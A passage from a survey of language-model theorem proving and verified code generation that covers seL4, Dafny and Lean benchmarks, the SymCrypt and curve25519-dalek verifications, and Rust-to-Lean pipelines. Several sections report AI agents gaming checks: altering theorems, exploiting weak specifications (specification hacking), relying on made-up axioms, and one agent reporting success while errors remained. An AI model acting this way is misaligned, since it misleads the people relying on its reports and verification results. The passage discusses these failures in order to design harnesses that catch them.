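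COPRA proved 48.3% of 118 theorems from CompCert. This figure is not comparable with Proverbot9001's 19.4%, though people sometimes put them side by side. To save money, Thakur and colleagues tested COPRA on a subset of the 501 theorems that included all 98 that Proverbot9001 had proved, so Proverbot9001 would score at least 83% on that subset. Afonso and colleagues compare the two systems more fairly, on 200 obligations from C programs that both had attempted in an earlier evaluation. COPRA proved 71 and Proverbot9001 proved 56.

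The most thorough attempt on seL4 also works step by step. He and colleagues trained small models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on 181,887 pairs of a proof state and the step that a human took next. At each round, their program picks up to five promising states and asks the model for 128 candidate steps in each. It ranks a state reached by *L* steps according to the average

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

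where each p is the probability that the model gave to that step. Every logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so without the division long proofs would almost always rank behind short ones.

Isabelle rejects many of the candidates. Some refer to a lemma that doesn't exist, and the program tries the most similar real names instead. Others apply a sensible lemma with the wrong tactic, and the program tries the same lemma with 12 common tactics. For 77 theorems the model proposed no valid first step at all, and these substitutions rescued about a quarter of them.

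The program then removes duplicate states and runs two tools, QuickCheck and Nitpick, that look for counterexamples to the remaining goals. A state with a counterexample can't lead to a proof, so the program discards it. For one theorem about overflow in signed machine arithmetic, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and the tools found counterexamples for 52.3% of the rest. This kind of filter wouldn't help with the interlock's failed goal, which is true for every possible history and so has no counterexample. The search could keep working on it.

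If the search runs out of budget, the program passes the 16 best states to Sledgehammer. Sledgehammer is Isabelle's "hammer", a tool that selects possibly relevant lemmas, translates the goal for automatic solvers, and uses a successful solver's result to build an Isabelle proof.

He and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model proved 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in their evaluation, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. Their counts of 2,167 proved and 692 unsolved give 75.8%. The discrepancy is larger for the ordinary test set, where they report 89.0% but their counts of 811 proved and 199 unsolved give 80.3%. By either calculation, the system did much better than Sledgehammer, and better than two earlier approaches based on language models, which proved under 10%.

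Each theorem counts equally in these percentages, however long its proof. Of the 393 theorems whose human proofs run to more than ten lines, the system proved about 20%. All the theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the evaluation. Of the failed searches with a recorded depth, 96% got at least 11 steps into a proof before the budget ran out.

### Writing the whole proof at once

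The alternative is to ask the model for a complete proof. *Baldur* (First et al., 2023) did this in Isabelle, using models that Google had trained on mathematical text. The researchers trained these models further on Isabelle proofs. For each of 6,336 test theorems, the system sampled a fixed number of complete proofs, typically 16 or 64, and succeeded if Isabelle accepted any of them. It proved 47.9% of the theorems.

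A second model received the failed proof and Isabelle's error message and wrote a new attempt. In one example, the first attempt used induction on a set without treating finite and infinite sets separately, and Isabelle returned an error because it could not determine which induction rule to use. Repair added only 1.5 percentage points.

Baldur proved fewer theorems than Thor, an existing tool that combines a language model, step-by-step search and Sledgehammer. Thor proved 57.0% of the same theorems, and the two together proved 65.7%. Thor benefits from Sledgehammer's solvers, which do well on goals that need many small deductions, but Sledgehammer does not normally try induction. Baldur could guess that a theorem needed induction and pick a suitable rule, so the two approaches are complementary.

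Later work suggests that the choice between single tactics and whole proofs matters less than it once seemed to. Afonso and colleagues ran ProofCoder both ways with the same model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, on 200 obligations from a software verification competition. It proved 119 one tactic at a time and 120 when it wrote whole proofs. Keeping the working part of a failed proof mattered far more. When the whole-proof version had to start again after every failure, it proved only 81. On 80 obligations from the Linux kernel, the same change cut its score from 48 to 24.

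### Finding lemmas

The last step of the interlock proof relies on a library lemma about the first ten elements of a list. A person who doesn't remember the lemma's name can search for it, but a model that relies on memory tends to invent a plausible one. This was the largest source of error in attempts to prove seL4 theorems. He et al. examined 7.77 million steps that their system tried on theorems it failed to prove, and about 61% of the errors involved lemmas, methods or constants that did not exist in that context.

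One remedy is retrieval, in which a program finds lemmas and earlier proofs that share words with the current goal and adds them to the prompt. On a random sample of 200 seL4 theorems, He and colleagues added one component at a time to DeepSeek v3.2, a general model that they had not trained on seL4:

| Configuration | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 alone | 5.5% |
| with tree search | 12.5% |
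| with tree search and retrieval | 33.0% |
| with tree search, retrieval and Sledgehammer | 52.0% |
| small model trained on seL4 proofs, with tree search and Sledgehammer | 70.0% |

Retrieval helped the general model more than search did, but the much smaller model outperformed the general one without using retrieval, because it had learned seL4's lemma names and special tactics in training. Before that training, the same small models proved almost nothing, even with tree search.

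Word-matching can easily miss the one lemma that a proof depends on. Zhou and colleagues criticize several earlier systems for this, since they choose the lemmas before the model has any idea how the proof might go. Their agent can search the project, and search again when an error shows that something is missing. It still matches names and text, so the model has to guess a word that appears in the lemma it needs. For a new module there may be nothing similar to find, as He and colleagues point out.

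### Using the checker as a teacher

The seL4 models learned by copying human steps, which limits them to the proofs that people have written. Reinforcement learning removes this limit. The model attempts many problems, the proof assistant accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to accepted proofs more likely. A persuasive but wrong argument gets no reward unless it exploits a bug in the checker.

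The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned to write Lean proofs by training on millions of problems that software had translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). Mistranslations probably do little harm during training, because the model can still practise on a problem that differs slightly from the original.

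For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates millions of variants of each one and trains on them before trying the original again. For the interlock, a variant might have only one key or a window of two steps. The two-step version is small enough to solve by listing the cases, and its solution might suggest the exact invariant.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem of the competition. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, it reached a silver medallist's score, although the computation took days. This showed that a model could learn to find difficult proofs using feedback from the proof checker. The result is weaker evidence about software because an Olympiad problem is short and self-contained, while a theorem about seL4 can depend on a long chain of project-specific definitions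 and lemmas. He et al. list reinforcement learning as future work for their system.

### General coding agents

By 2026, general models had become good enough at programming that several groups stopped designing their own proof searches. They instead gave the theorem to a coding agent, which can read the project's files, look up lemmas, edit the proof and decide when to abandon a plan.

Kan and colleagues did this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7. Their harness, Aria, removes the proof of an existing lemma and has the agent write a new one. When Rocq rejects an attempt, Aria returns the failed line, the error message and the remaining goal. The agent can retry up to 30 times and can refer to its earlier attempts. Aria stops any tactic that runs for more than 300 seconds, because a tactic that never finishes produces no error message for the agent to use.

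The main test was Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. Its proofs have to cover every way the threads can interleave, and some take experts days to write. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules, 79.2% of them on the first attempt. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of Rust's standard libraries and all 318 in reglang, a library about regular languages. Earlier language-model provers had proved about one in eight of the reglang lemmas.

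Kan and colleagues conclude that hand-built proof strategies are unnecessary. Their comparison on reglang can't fully establish this, because the earlier provers also used weaker models. Zhou and colleagues ran a better test by giving the same model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, to their own agent, RAIN, and to PALM, an earlier system with hand-written rules for repairing failed proofs. On 93 theorems from open-source Rocq projects that both could run, PALM proved 61 in 40 attempts and RAIN proved 84 in one.

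Afonso and colleagues found that ProofCoder had a smaller advantage over AutoRocq, which already left many decisions to the model. With gpt-6-sol in both systems, ProofCoder proved 60% of their 280 obligations and AutoRocq 47%. Switching AutoRocq from GPT-4.1 to the newer gpt-6-sol had also raised the number of competition obligations it proved from 70 to 94 out of 200.

Some specialised help is still useful. Without the extra goals and error messages that RAIN collects, its success rate per attempt fell from 90.9% to 86.8%. The benefit shrinks as models improve, at least in theorems proved. With Qwen3.5-Flash, a weaker model, RAIN succeeded in 36.7% of attempts and Claude Code in 24.2%. OpenAI's general agent, Codex, did slightly better than RAIN with GPT-5.4, at 94.7% against 92.7%.

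An agent that can edit files can make its task easier by changing the theorem, whether by accident or otherwise. For example, if it removed `take 10` from the interlock's theorem, the theorem would claim only that someone had turned each key at some time in the past. The simple induction that failed earlier would then succeed, and Lean would accept the result. Aria and RAIN therefore compare the final theorem with the original. They also reject proofs that skip a step or add an axiom.

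### Whether the models had seen the proofs

Most of these theorems already have published proofs, and a model may have learned them during training. seL4, CompCert and Iris are all public. The test sets differ in how seriously this affects them:

| System and model | Test set | Proved | Published proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aria, Claude Opus 4.7 | 4,257 Iris lemmas | all | yes |
| Aria, Claude Opus 4.7 | 72 lemmas from the unfinished Lean version of Iris | all | in Rocq, but not in Lean |
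| RAIN, DeepSeek-v4-flash | 100 theorems from established Rocq projects | 89.8% of attempts | yes |
| RAIN, DeepSeek-v4-flash | 100 theorems from Parcas, a new Rocq project | 93.3% of attempts | posted a month after the model's release |
| ProofCoder, gpt-6-sol | 200 software competition obligations | 60% | none |
| ProofCoder, gpt-6-sol | 80 Linux kernel obligations | 60% | none |

Kan et al. ran their agent without a network connection or access to the project's history, so it could not look up the missing proofs. They argue that it had not memorized them either, because its proofs differ from the originals in all but trivial cases. He et al. make a similar argument about seL4, where they found that their system's proofs had little text in common with the human ones, and less as the proofs got longer. In one case, the system wrote a 29-step script where a human expert had written a single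 line.

This is good evidence against copying, but a model can learn from a proof without reproducing its text. It may have learned which lemma matters or what to do induction on, which are often the difficult parts. The evidence from the Lean lemmas has the same weakness, since the corresponding Rocq files were public and a model could have reused their ideas in Lean.

The Parcas test is more convincing because the model can hardly have trained on those proofs. DeepSeek released the model on 24 April 2026, and Parcas was first posted on 29 May. RAIN did about as well on Parcas as on the older projects. If it had relied heavily on remembered proofs, its score should have dropped, unless the Parcas theorems are easier. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still have learned general patterns from similar projects, but this would help it on a real project too.

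ProofCoder's obligations avoid this problem because nobody has published proofs of them, but some may be false as stated and so have no proof. Frama-C, the tool Sandia uses for C code, or a similar tool generated them from annotated programs, and a missing annotation can make an obligation impossible to prove. The agent therefore solved at least 60% of the provable obligations. The competition used the 200 obligations with the most terms from a larger collection. The 60% figure may be a better guide than the figures near 100% to how agents perform on new C code.

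### What the tests leave out

CompCert and seL4 are the closest of these projects to high-consequence software, but the evidence on them is older or less direct than the evidence on Iris. Kan and colleagues did not test their agent on either. The established projects used to test RAIN came from a collection that includes CompCert. Given ten attempts per theorem, RAIN failed only on theorems from a proof of the four-colour theorem, so it must have proved any CompCert theorems in the sample.

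In a study by He and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 tried to prove seL4's theorem about swapping two capabilities. Both models misused seL4's special tactics and invented lemmas, even after several rounds of error messages. However, they worked from a prompt and could not search the project as a coding agent would. It is not yet known how well a current agent would do on all of seL4.

Most of the theorems in the test sets also have short proofs. In the collection that Zhou and colleagues sampled from, about 92% have human proofs of thirty steps or fewer. RAIN succeeded in 95.7% of its attempts on sampled theorems with proofs of that length and in 51.8% on the rest, although only 11 theorems in the sample had longer proofs. Stronger models seem to handle long proofs better. Kan and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6, a model with public weights, matched Claude Opus 4.7 on 40 lemmas with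 short proofs. Kimi K2.6 often failed on lemmas whose proofs ran past fifty lines, while Opus 4.7 wrote correct proofs of more than two hundred lines.

More basically, when researchers delete one proof from a finished project and ask a model to replace it, they don't test whether the model can come up with the lemmas. The lemma's statement is still there, and so are the other lemmas that people found useful on the way to the main theorem. Kan and colleagues noticed that their agent often looked for a similar lemma nearby and adapted its proof. The agent's success also depended on how people had divided up the work. The Lean version of Iris splits some of its algebra into 72 small lemmas where the Rocq version has 49 larger ones, and the agent proved 90.3% of the small ones on its first attempt, compared with 75.5% of the larger ones.

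In a new project, someone has to discover those statements, as the seL4 team did with its invariants. A test built from the interlock in the usual way would give the model the statement `timerA_exact` and require only a proof, so the model would never have to notice that `timerA_recent` was too weak. The C obligations in ProofCoder's tests also leave out this work, because the programmers who annotated the code had already written the loop invariants.

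## Writing the program and its proof together

In most of the tests described so far, people had already written the program. In verified code generation, also called vericoding, the model receives a specification and must write both the program and the contracts, loop invariants, lemmas and proofs that the checker needs to accept it. Tan (2026) points out in the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that the parts can fail separately. The code may run without doing what people wanted, the specification may be too weak to matter, and the proof may fail even when the code and specification are nearly right.

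### One function in Dafny

Suppose the interlock's designers replaced each timer with a log of that key's last ten readings. The controller would then need a function that reports whether a log contains a turn. In Dafny, the model would receive two lines:

```dafny
method KeyTurned(log: seq<bool>) returns (found: bool)
  ensures found <==> exists k :: 0 <= k < |log| && log[k]
```

`log` is a sequence of true-or-false readings and `|log|` is its length. The line that starts with `ensures` is the contract. It requires `found` to be true on return exactly when at least one reading in the log is true. The model has to write the body, and an obvious first attempt goes through the readings one at a time:

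```dafny
{
  found := false;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |log|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |log|
  {
    if log[i] { found := true; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

This program is correct, but Dafny reports that it could not prove the postcondition, the condition after `ensures`. Dafny can't run the loop for every possible log length, so it reasons about one arbitrary pass. After the loop, it keeps only what the invariants state about the variables the loop changes. The only invariant here keeps `i` within the log and does not mention `found`, so the solver must allow for `found` being either true or false at the end.

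The error message points to the contract, and the model has to work out that a line is missing from the loop. It might add this one:

```dafny
    invariant found ==> exists k :: 0 <= k < i && log[k]
```

This means that if `found` is true, at least one of the readings so far was a turn. Dafny can prove it but then reports the same error as before, because the invariant still allows `found` to be false after a turn. The loop needs the statement in both directions:

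```dafny
    invariant found <==> exists k :: 0 <= k < i && log[k]
```

Dafny's solver now proves three things without further help. Before the loop starts, the program has examined no readings and `found` is false, so the invariant holds. Each pass examines exactly one more reading, so if the invariant holds before a pass, it holds afterwards. When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the log and the invariant becomes the contract. The model still had to find a statement strong enough for induction, as it did for the timers in Lean, but it didn't have to write any proof steps.

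### Why the scores in Lean were lower

The vericoding benchmark, published in September 2025, contains 12,504 specifications across Dafny, Verus and Lean. Tan reports that in the first results, off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks.

Part of the difference comes from how much the model has to write. In Dafny, a few annotations are often enough, while in Lean the model has to write the whole proof and find the lemmas for it in a mathematical library that had more than two million lines by 2025.

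The test conditions made this worse. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), another MIT thesis from the same group, the benchmark's harness gave the model five attempts on most Lean tasks. Each new prompt contained the original file, the last failed code and the error log, but no record of attempts before that. The model also could not search the library, which matters much more in Lean than in Dafny.

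Some of the Lean tasks also began as Dafny or Verus programs that a language model translated. A condition that suits an automatic solver may be awkward to prove step by step, so the translated tasks may have been harder than ones designed for Lean.

### From 27% to 95% in Lean

Yao tested how much of the low Lean score came from the set-up. He chose the 423 Lean tasks whose specifications he considered most reliable. They are all 189 tasks of Verina, a separate Lean benchmark, 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, and 172 adapted from a collection of Verus programs. He left out sets whose specifications were automatically translated from informal documentation or Python code.

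OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of these tasks with the original harness and no reasoning before the answer, slightly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in the original evaluation. Yao then let the model reason first, keep its earlier attempts in the conversation and search the library. Each request to the model counted as one call, whether the model used it to search or to submit code.

| Tasks | Original harness, five attempts | Agent, 10 calls | Agent, 50 calls |
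|---|---|---|---|
| Large-number arithmetic (62) | 9.7% | 19.4% | 87.1% |
| Adapted from Verus (172) | 33.1% | 75.0% | 96.5% |
| Verina (189) | 21.7% | 60.3% | 96.3% |
| All 423 | 24.6% | 60.3% | 95.0% |

The same model went from solving a quarter of the tasks to solving nearly all of them, so the early Lean scores depended on the harness at least as much as on the model. Yao made all three changes together, so his results can't show which mattered most. He also did not rerun Dafny or Verus, so the results don't show whether a gap between the languages remains.

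Allowing more calls helped most on the large-number tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 20 of the 62 within 20 calls and 42 within 30. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, solved only 17.7% of these tasks with 50 calls, and 57.0% of all 423 tasks. The ten-call run with GPT-5.4 cost about 15 cents a task at list prices, assuming the provider charges nothing for rereading earlier parts of the conversation.

Scores on Verina have risen similarly. Tan cites an early result in which OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but successful proofs for only 4.9%. The 96.3% in Yao's table comes from a newer model with many more attempts, so the difference from 4.9% reflects the whole set-up and not just the model.

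### Adding search or training

Yao also tried to improve on the plain agent with tree search. A parent agent started several subagents, gave each a different proof strategy and up to five turns, read their reports, and could adopt a partial proof as the starting point for the next round. With the same total of 50 calls, tree search solved 67.8% of the tasks, compared with 95.0% for the plain agent.

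The subagents started with no memory of earlier library searches and spent their turns repeating them. In the first round, they made 11.5 searches per submission, compared with 5.3 for the plain agent. When Yao let new subagents inherit an earlier subagent's full conversation, the score rose to 88.2%.

On the large-number tasks, this version led the plain agent up to about 120,000 tokens per task, then fell behind and finished at 72.6%. Yao suggests that trying different strategies early helps, but that each decision by the parent interrupts the long run of attempts that the hardest tasks need. ProofCoder's results on C obligations fit this explanation, since it did much worse when it had to discard the working part of a failed proof.

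In his thesis, Tan used reinforcement learning to train open-source models to write Dafny programs, with the results of compiling and verifying the programs as the reward. On tasks derived from a set of ordinary programming exercises, the verified score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. When he examined the output, he found that models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems, which he calls specification hacking.

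If the contract for `KeyTurned` used `==>` instead of `<==>`, the body `found := false;` would satisfy it without a loop, the same trick as the interlock whose output is always off. Training would then reinforce that answer.

Tan removed the weak tasks he could identify and let the model see the verifier's errors and try again. The share of verified programs then rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs used different tasks, so subtracting one gain from the other would not show how much of the first came from weak tasks. The second gain is still the better guide to what the models learned.

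He had more success helping the model while it worked. In Lean, he kept the model fixed and added a program that splits a task into subgoals, passes on the checker's errors and revises failed proofs. This raised the pass rate on a pilot set of vericoding tasks from 46.2% to 69.2% and solved 7 of 42 Verina tasks that had remained unsolved.

### What a nearly perfect score means

Yao concludes that current models have nearly exhausted the benchmark. Max Tegmark, who supervised both theses, helped create the benchmark, so this judgment comes from someone connected to it. Still, the result shows that a general model with a checker and a library search can usually write and prove a small function when given the specification, which the test did not require it to write.

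The model may also have trained on some of the tasks. Yao notes that OpenAI gives GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, just before the benchmark appeared, but that the tasks could still have entered later stages of training. The risk is greater for Verina, which had been public since May 2025.

Size is the larger limitation. A function like `KeyTurned` needs one good invariant, whereas a library needs hundreds of intermediate statements that have to fit together across files. Tan built a benchmark for proofs at the scale of a library, Dalek-Bench, from an effort to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that the messaging app Signal uses. He describes his preliminary results on it as weak.

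### Verifying Microsoft's cryptographic library

Cryptographic libraries make good test cases because public standards define what they should compute and small mistakes can break their security. SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux, and Microsoft is gradually moving it from C to Rust. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,680 lines of Rust, including SymCrypt code and experimental additions. AI agents wrote about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof, or about seven and a half lines of proof per line of Rust.

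People concentrated on the specifications. The Lean versions of the standards total 2,827 lines, including descriptions of special processor instructions, and follow the published text almost line by line so that a reviewer can compare the two. The researchers also ran these specifications on official test data to catch transcription mistakes, and proved properties that the standards state without proof, for example that the chance of a decryption failure stays below the stated bound.

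An automatic tool translates the Rust code into a Lean model, and the agents prove that the model meets the specification. They first write a theorem statement for every Rust function, with its preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, and leave all the proofs empty. People then review the main theorems, because finding a missing precondition halfway through the proofs wastes a lot of work. After the review, the agents fill in the proofs, often in parallel. They need human approval to change a specification, an axiom or the Rust code.

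A simplified routine from ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that should resist quantum computers, shows what one of these proofs covers. ML-KEM does arithmetic modulo 3329, and for a number *x* below 2 × 3329 the code finds the remainder without dividing:

quotient = ⌊*x* · 1,290,168 / 2³²⌋

remainder = *x* − 3329 · quotient

The constant is 2³²/3329 rounded up, so multiplying by it and then dividing by 2³², which a processor does by shifting bits, replaces a division by 3329. The quotient is 0 for every *x* up to 3328 and 1 for larger *x*, as required, because 3328 · 1,290,168 is slightly less than 2³² and 3329 · 1,290,168 is slightly more. The theorem also guarantees that no step overflows and that the subtraction never goes below zero. Lean's tactics prove the theorem automatically, but most of the library's functions are much longer.

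Sometimes the agents had a mathematical argument to follow. ML-KEM fills an array with random numbers below 3329 by drawing 12-bit numbers from a hash function and discarding those that are too large. Nothing in the code limits how many it might discard, so the proof has to show that the loop ends. Barbosa and Schwabe had published an argument that it does. The hash function's internal state changes by a permutation of a finite set, so it must eventually return to its starting value, which contains long runs of zeros. Zero is below 3329, so each return supplies numbers that the loop accepts. An agent turned this argument into a 1,400-line Lean proof in less than an hour.

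The work also exposed mistakes in the Rust code. One was in a function for FrodoKEM, another key-exchange scheme, that should return 255 if two arrays are equal and 0 otherwise. The function combines all the differences into one 16-bit number, subtracts 1 and shifts the result right, but it shifted by 8 bits instead of 16. If the arrays differed somewhere in each of the 16 bit positions, the combined number was 65,535 and the function returned 255, wrongly reporting the arrays as equal. Ho and colleagues call this dangerous because the program could then return a value that depends on a secret it should have withheld.

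They also found an error in the SHA-3 hash function that gave wrong output bytes when a caller requested the output in several pieces. When the agent could not complete the proof for that case, it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix. SymCrypt's team had independently found the same bug by comparing implementations on test inputs, which confirms that the bug was real and that it could be found without a proof.

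Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that test versions of Windows already use the verified SHA-3 and ML-KEM code. Several other algorithms are experimental, and Ho and colleagues do not claim they are ready for production. The verified ML-KEM ran 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the C version at its two main operations, but the verified SHA-2 was up to 40% slower than the C code. The theorems cover only the correctness of results, so they don't rule out an attacker learning secrets from the program's timing.

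To compare Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers picked seven hard proofs, each of which they thought would take a person hours and hundreds of lines. Only Opus 5 finished all seven within single sessions. It was about 2.8 times as fast and 2.5 times as cheap as Opus 4.8, with proofs of similar length. The averages include only successful runs, so a model that fails on an expensive proof can look cheaper than it is. This may understate Opus 5's lead, but seven proofs are too few for a precise ratio.

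Ho and colleagues estimate that verification from scratch cost a few dollars per line of Rust, with large differences between algorithms and models. At that rate, 16,680 lines would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Early in the project, one layer of ML-KEM took about six months to verify. By the end, an agent could formalize, implement and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. The tools and the models both improved over that period, and the researchers do not try to separate their effects.

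### A new proof of curve25519-dalek

The SymCrypt project ran for many months, and experts improved the tools as they went. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system could write most of a library's proof in one continuous effort. Their system, CryptoProver, runs the coding agent Claude Code in a loop with Verus. They applied it to curve25519-dalek, for which three people had already written a Verus proof in what they described as a focused five-month effort.

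CryptoProver finished in 11.4 hours, with $466.99 in recorded API cost, the charge for using the model. People had supplied a good deal in advance:

- the Rust code, which the agent could not change
- the contracts of the public functions in the four modules at issue
- the definitions in which those contracts are written, such as the encoding of a point on the curve
- a trusted library of facts about arithmetic, including 48 axioms
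- the division of the work into targets, and the order in which to attempt them
- a harness that they had developed on this same library

The agent had to write everything between the public contracts and the trusted library, including the contracts of the internal lemmas. Tests that delete one proof from a finished project usually leave out this work. When the agent wrote a false internal lemma, a machine-checked counterexample exposed it, and the agent corrected the statement. In an earlier run, one such lemma was false when *x* was 0 and *y* was *p* + 1, where *p* is the prime modulus, because the agent had omitted the requirement that the inputs be below *p*. The harness then froze internal lemmas, so the run got stuck until Sun and colleagues allowed the agent to revise its own statements.

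The final proof has 196 proof functions and about half as many lines as the human proof of the same part of the library, which has 235 proof functions. Of the 196, 108 have no counterpart in the human proof. Part of the structure was already available to the agent. Code that it could not edit still called some of the deleted lemmas by name, and the agent began by declaring those. The files also kept about 5,800 lines of comments from the verified version, three of which described proof strategies. The researchers blocked access to the original proof during the run, but the proof was public, so the model could have learned from it in training.

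Sun and colleagues also ran the same model, Claude Fable 5, in Claude Code without their harness. It stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported success, but five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. It had checked individual modules but quit before the check of the whole library finished. Like Kan and colleagues' harness, CryptoProver leaves the proof strategy to the agent. Its harness controls what counts as finished, partly because an earlier version accepted proofs that relied on axioms the agent made up.

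Claude Opus 4.8 also completed the task with the harness, in 62.3 hours and for $856.55. Sun and colleagues treat each run as a demonstration that the result is possible, not as an estimate of typical performance. They also warn against directly comparing 11.4 hours with five months, because the five months are calendar time and the human team's work had already produced much of what CryptoProver received.

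In a larger run, the agent filled in proofs across the whole library. Its version was shorter than the human proof, but people would probably find it harder to repair during later maintenance. The agent had the solver handle difficult multiplication facts in one step 409 times, compared with 92 in the human proof. When such a step exceeds the solver's limits, the error does not identify which part of the algebra failed. The human proof often took small steps, each with its own check, so the error identified the step that failed.

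In their final test, Sun and colleagues applied the system to RustCrypto's implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher. Nobody had verified this implementation before, so the model could not have learned its proof, although verified versions of ChaCha20 existed in other languages. People wrote a formal version of the published standard and checked it independently. Claude Opus 4.8 then completed the proof in one round, in 15 minutes and for $4.14. The task was much smaller than the first library, with 13 items for Verus to check instead of 2,031. It also covered only the portable version of the code, not the faster ones that use special processor instructions.

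### Existing code and code designed for proof

For both libraries, most of the work went into proving Rust code that already existed. In many earlier verified cryptography projects, specialists wrote programs in languages designed for proof, and tools translated these into C or assembly. Ho and colleagues report that product engineers distrust such code because they have to maintain it. Proving the code that the engineers wrote avoids this problem and makes it possible to verify software already in use.

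This makes the proof harder. A fast version of SHA-3 does hundreds of small operations in each pass of its loop, in an order that suits the processor, while the standard describes a few simple transformations. To connect the two, Ho and colleagues built a command that groups stretches of the translated code into helper functions and proves that the grouping doesn't change what the code does. This gives the proof a convenient structure without changing the Rust.

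When a model writes the program too, it can choose a structure that is easy to prove, such as the log of key readings. With a timer, the proof needs an invariant that ties each reading to the exact age of the turn. With a log, the controller checks directly what the theorem requires, and the main invariant is that the log contains the latest ten readings. The log takes ten bits per key instead of the timer's four, but the difference hardly matters in a press controller. Designers of new controllers as simple as the ones Armstrong describes at Sandia can often make such choices, but SymCrypt's engineers usually can't because they need speed on many processors.

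People wrote existing code separately from the formal specification, so a mistake in either is likely to show up as a mismatch, as one did in the FrodoKEM comparison. A program that a model writes only to satisfy the specification lacks this check. Ho and colleagues had an agent write a Rust implementation of ML-DSA, a signature standard, by following the standard, SymCrypt's C code and SymCrypt's Rust code for ML-KEM. The researchers verified the result and also ran SymCrypt's own tests on it, which gave some evidence independent of the formal specification.

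## Extending the proof to the compiled program

Ho and colleagues proved their theorems about a Lean model of SymCrypt's Rust code. A Windows computer runs machine code that a compiler generates from the same Rust. The theorems hold for the machine code only if the compiler and the tool that built the Lean model both preserved the program's meaning, and nobody has proved either one correct.

The build process can also insert code that no reader of the source would notice. In 2024, an attacker did this to liblzma, a compression library in many Linux systems. Its readable source looked harmless, but a script in the release package extracted a backdoor from files disguised as test data and linked it into the library. A proof about the source would still have been valid even though the compiled library contained the backdoor.

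Engineers can narrow the gap in three ways:

| Approach | What the proof describes | What people still trust, besides the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the source into the proof assistant | A model of the source code | The translator, the compiler, the linker, the hardware |
| Use a verified compiler | The source code, joined to a theorem about the compiler | The linker and libraries, the model of assembly language, the hardware |
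| Prove the binary | The bytes that the processor runs | The model of the processor and operating system, the hardware |

### Translating the source

Aeneas, the translator in the SymCrypt project, relies on a rule of the Rust language. Suppose the press controller counts a timer down with this function:

```rust
fn count_down(timer: &mut u8) {
    if *timer > 0 { *timer -= 1; }
}
```

`&mut u8` means that the function may change the caller's byte in place. Rust's compiler lets only one part of a program hold such permission at a time, so nothing else can see or alter the timer during the call. Aeneas can therefore replace the change in place with a function that takes the old value and returns the new one, much like this:

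```lean
def count_down (timer : U8) : Result U8 :=
  if timer > 0#u8 then timer - 1#u8 else ok timer
```

The proof no longer has to deal with memory, which is usually the most laborious part of reasoning about C. The Lean model uses `Result` because the subtraction can fail. If the programmer had left out the test, a timer at zero would produce a failure in the model, and the theorem that `count_down` never fails would be false.

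A tool called Charon extracts the program from the Rust compiler for Aeneas. hax does a similar job in a different way. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) combine either Aeneas or hax with two Lean libraries, ArkLib and CompPoly, which already define the mathematics that the cryptographic code should compute. Two commercial AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, then work on the proofs. The researchers' company, Runtime Verification, applies the pipeline to production Rust, but the translators do not accept all Rust code.

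Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes how the engineers rewrote `fold_matrix`, a function from the cryptographic toolkit Plonky3, as `fold_step` before translating it. They would also rewrite code that mixes computation with input and output. The theorem is then about the rewritten function, and someone has to show that the original does the same thing.

The pipeline also handles only safe Rust. Programmers mark a block `unsafe` when they need operations the compiler can't check, such as reading a fixed memory address. Runtime Verification proposes to prove the safe core with Aeneas or hax and to evaluate newer tools for the unsafe code. One of them, cargo-anneal, extends Aeneas so that programmers can write specifications and proofs for unsafe code as comments in that code. The company says parts of Signal's software would need this approach.

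Signal already had some proofs of this kind. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs made with hax for new code that protects conversations against quantum computers. The proofs run automatically whenever Signal's engineers change the code, and they flag changes that could make the program crash. They cover only the core of the new code. Cryspen also had to improve its models of Rust's standard libraries, which anyone relying on such proofs must trust too.

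*Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, announced a larger project called Signal Shot at a workshop in Paris in April 2026. Lean FRO (2026) calls it a "public moonshot", and Signal is a partner. The project aims to verify both the protocol and the complete app by translating the Rust code with Aeneas and proving the result correct in Lean. Tegmark presented a map for dividing the work among contributors, which shows which functions call which and the verification status of each. The calls matter because a theorem about one function usually depends on theorems about everything it calls.

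### Using a verified compiler

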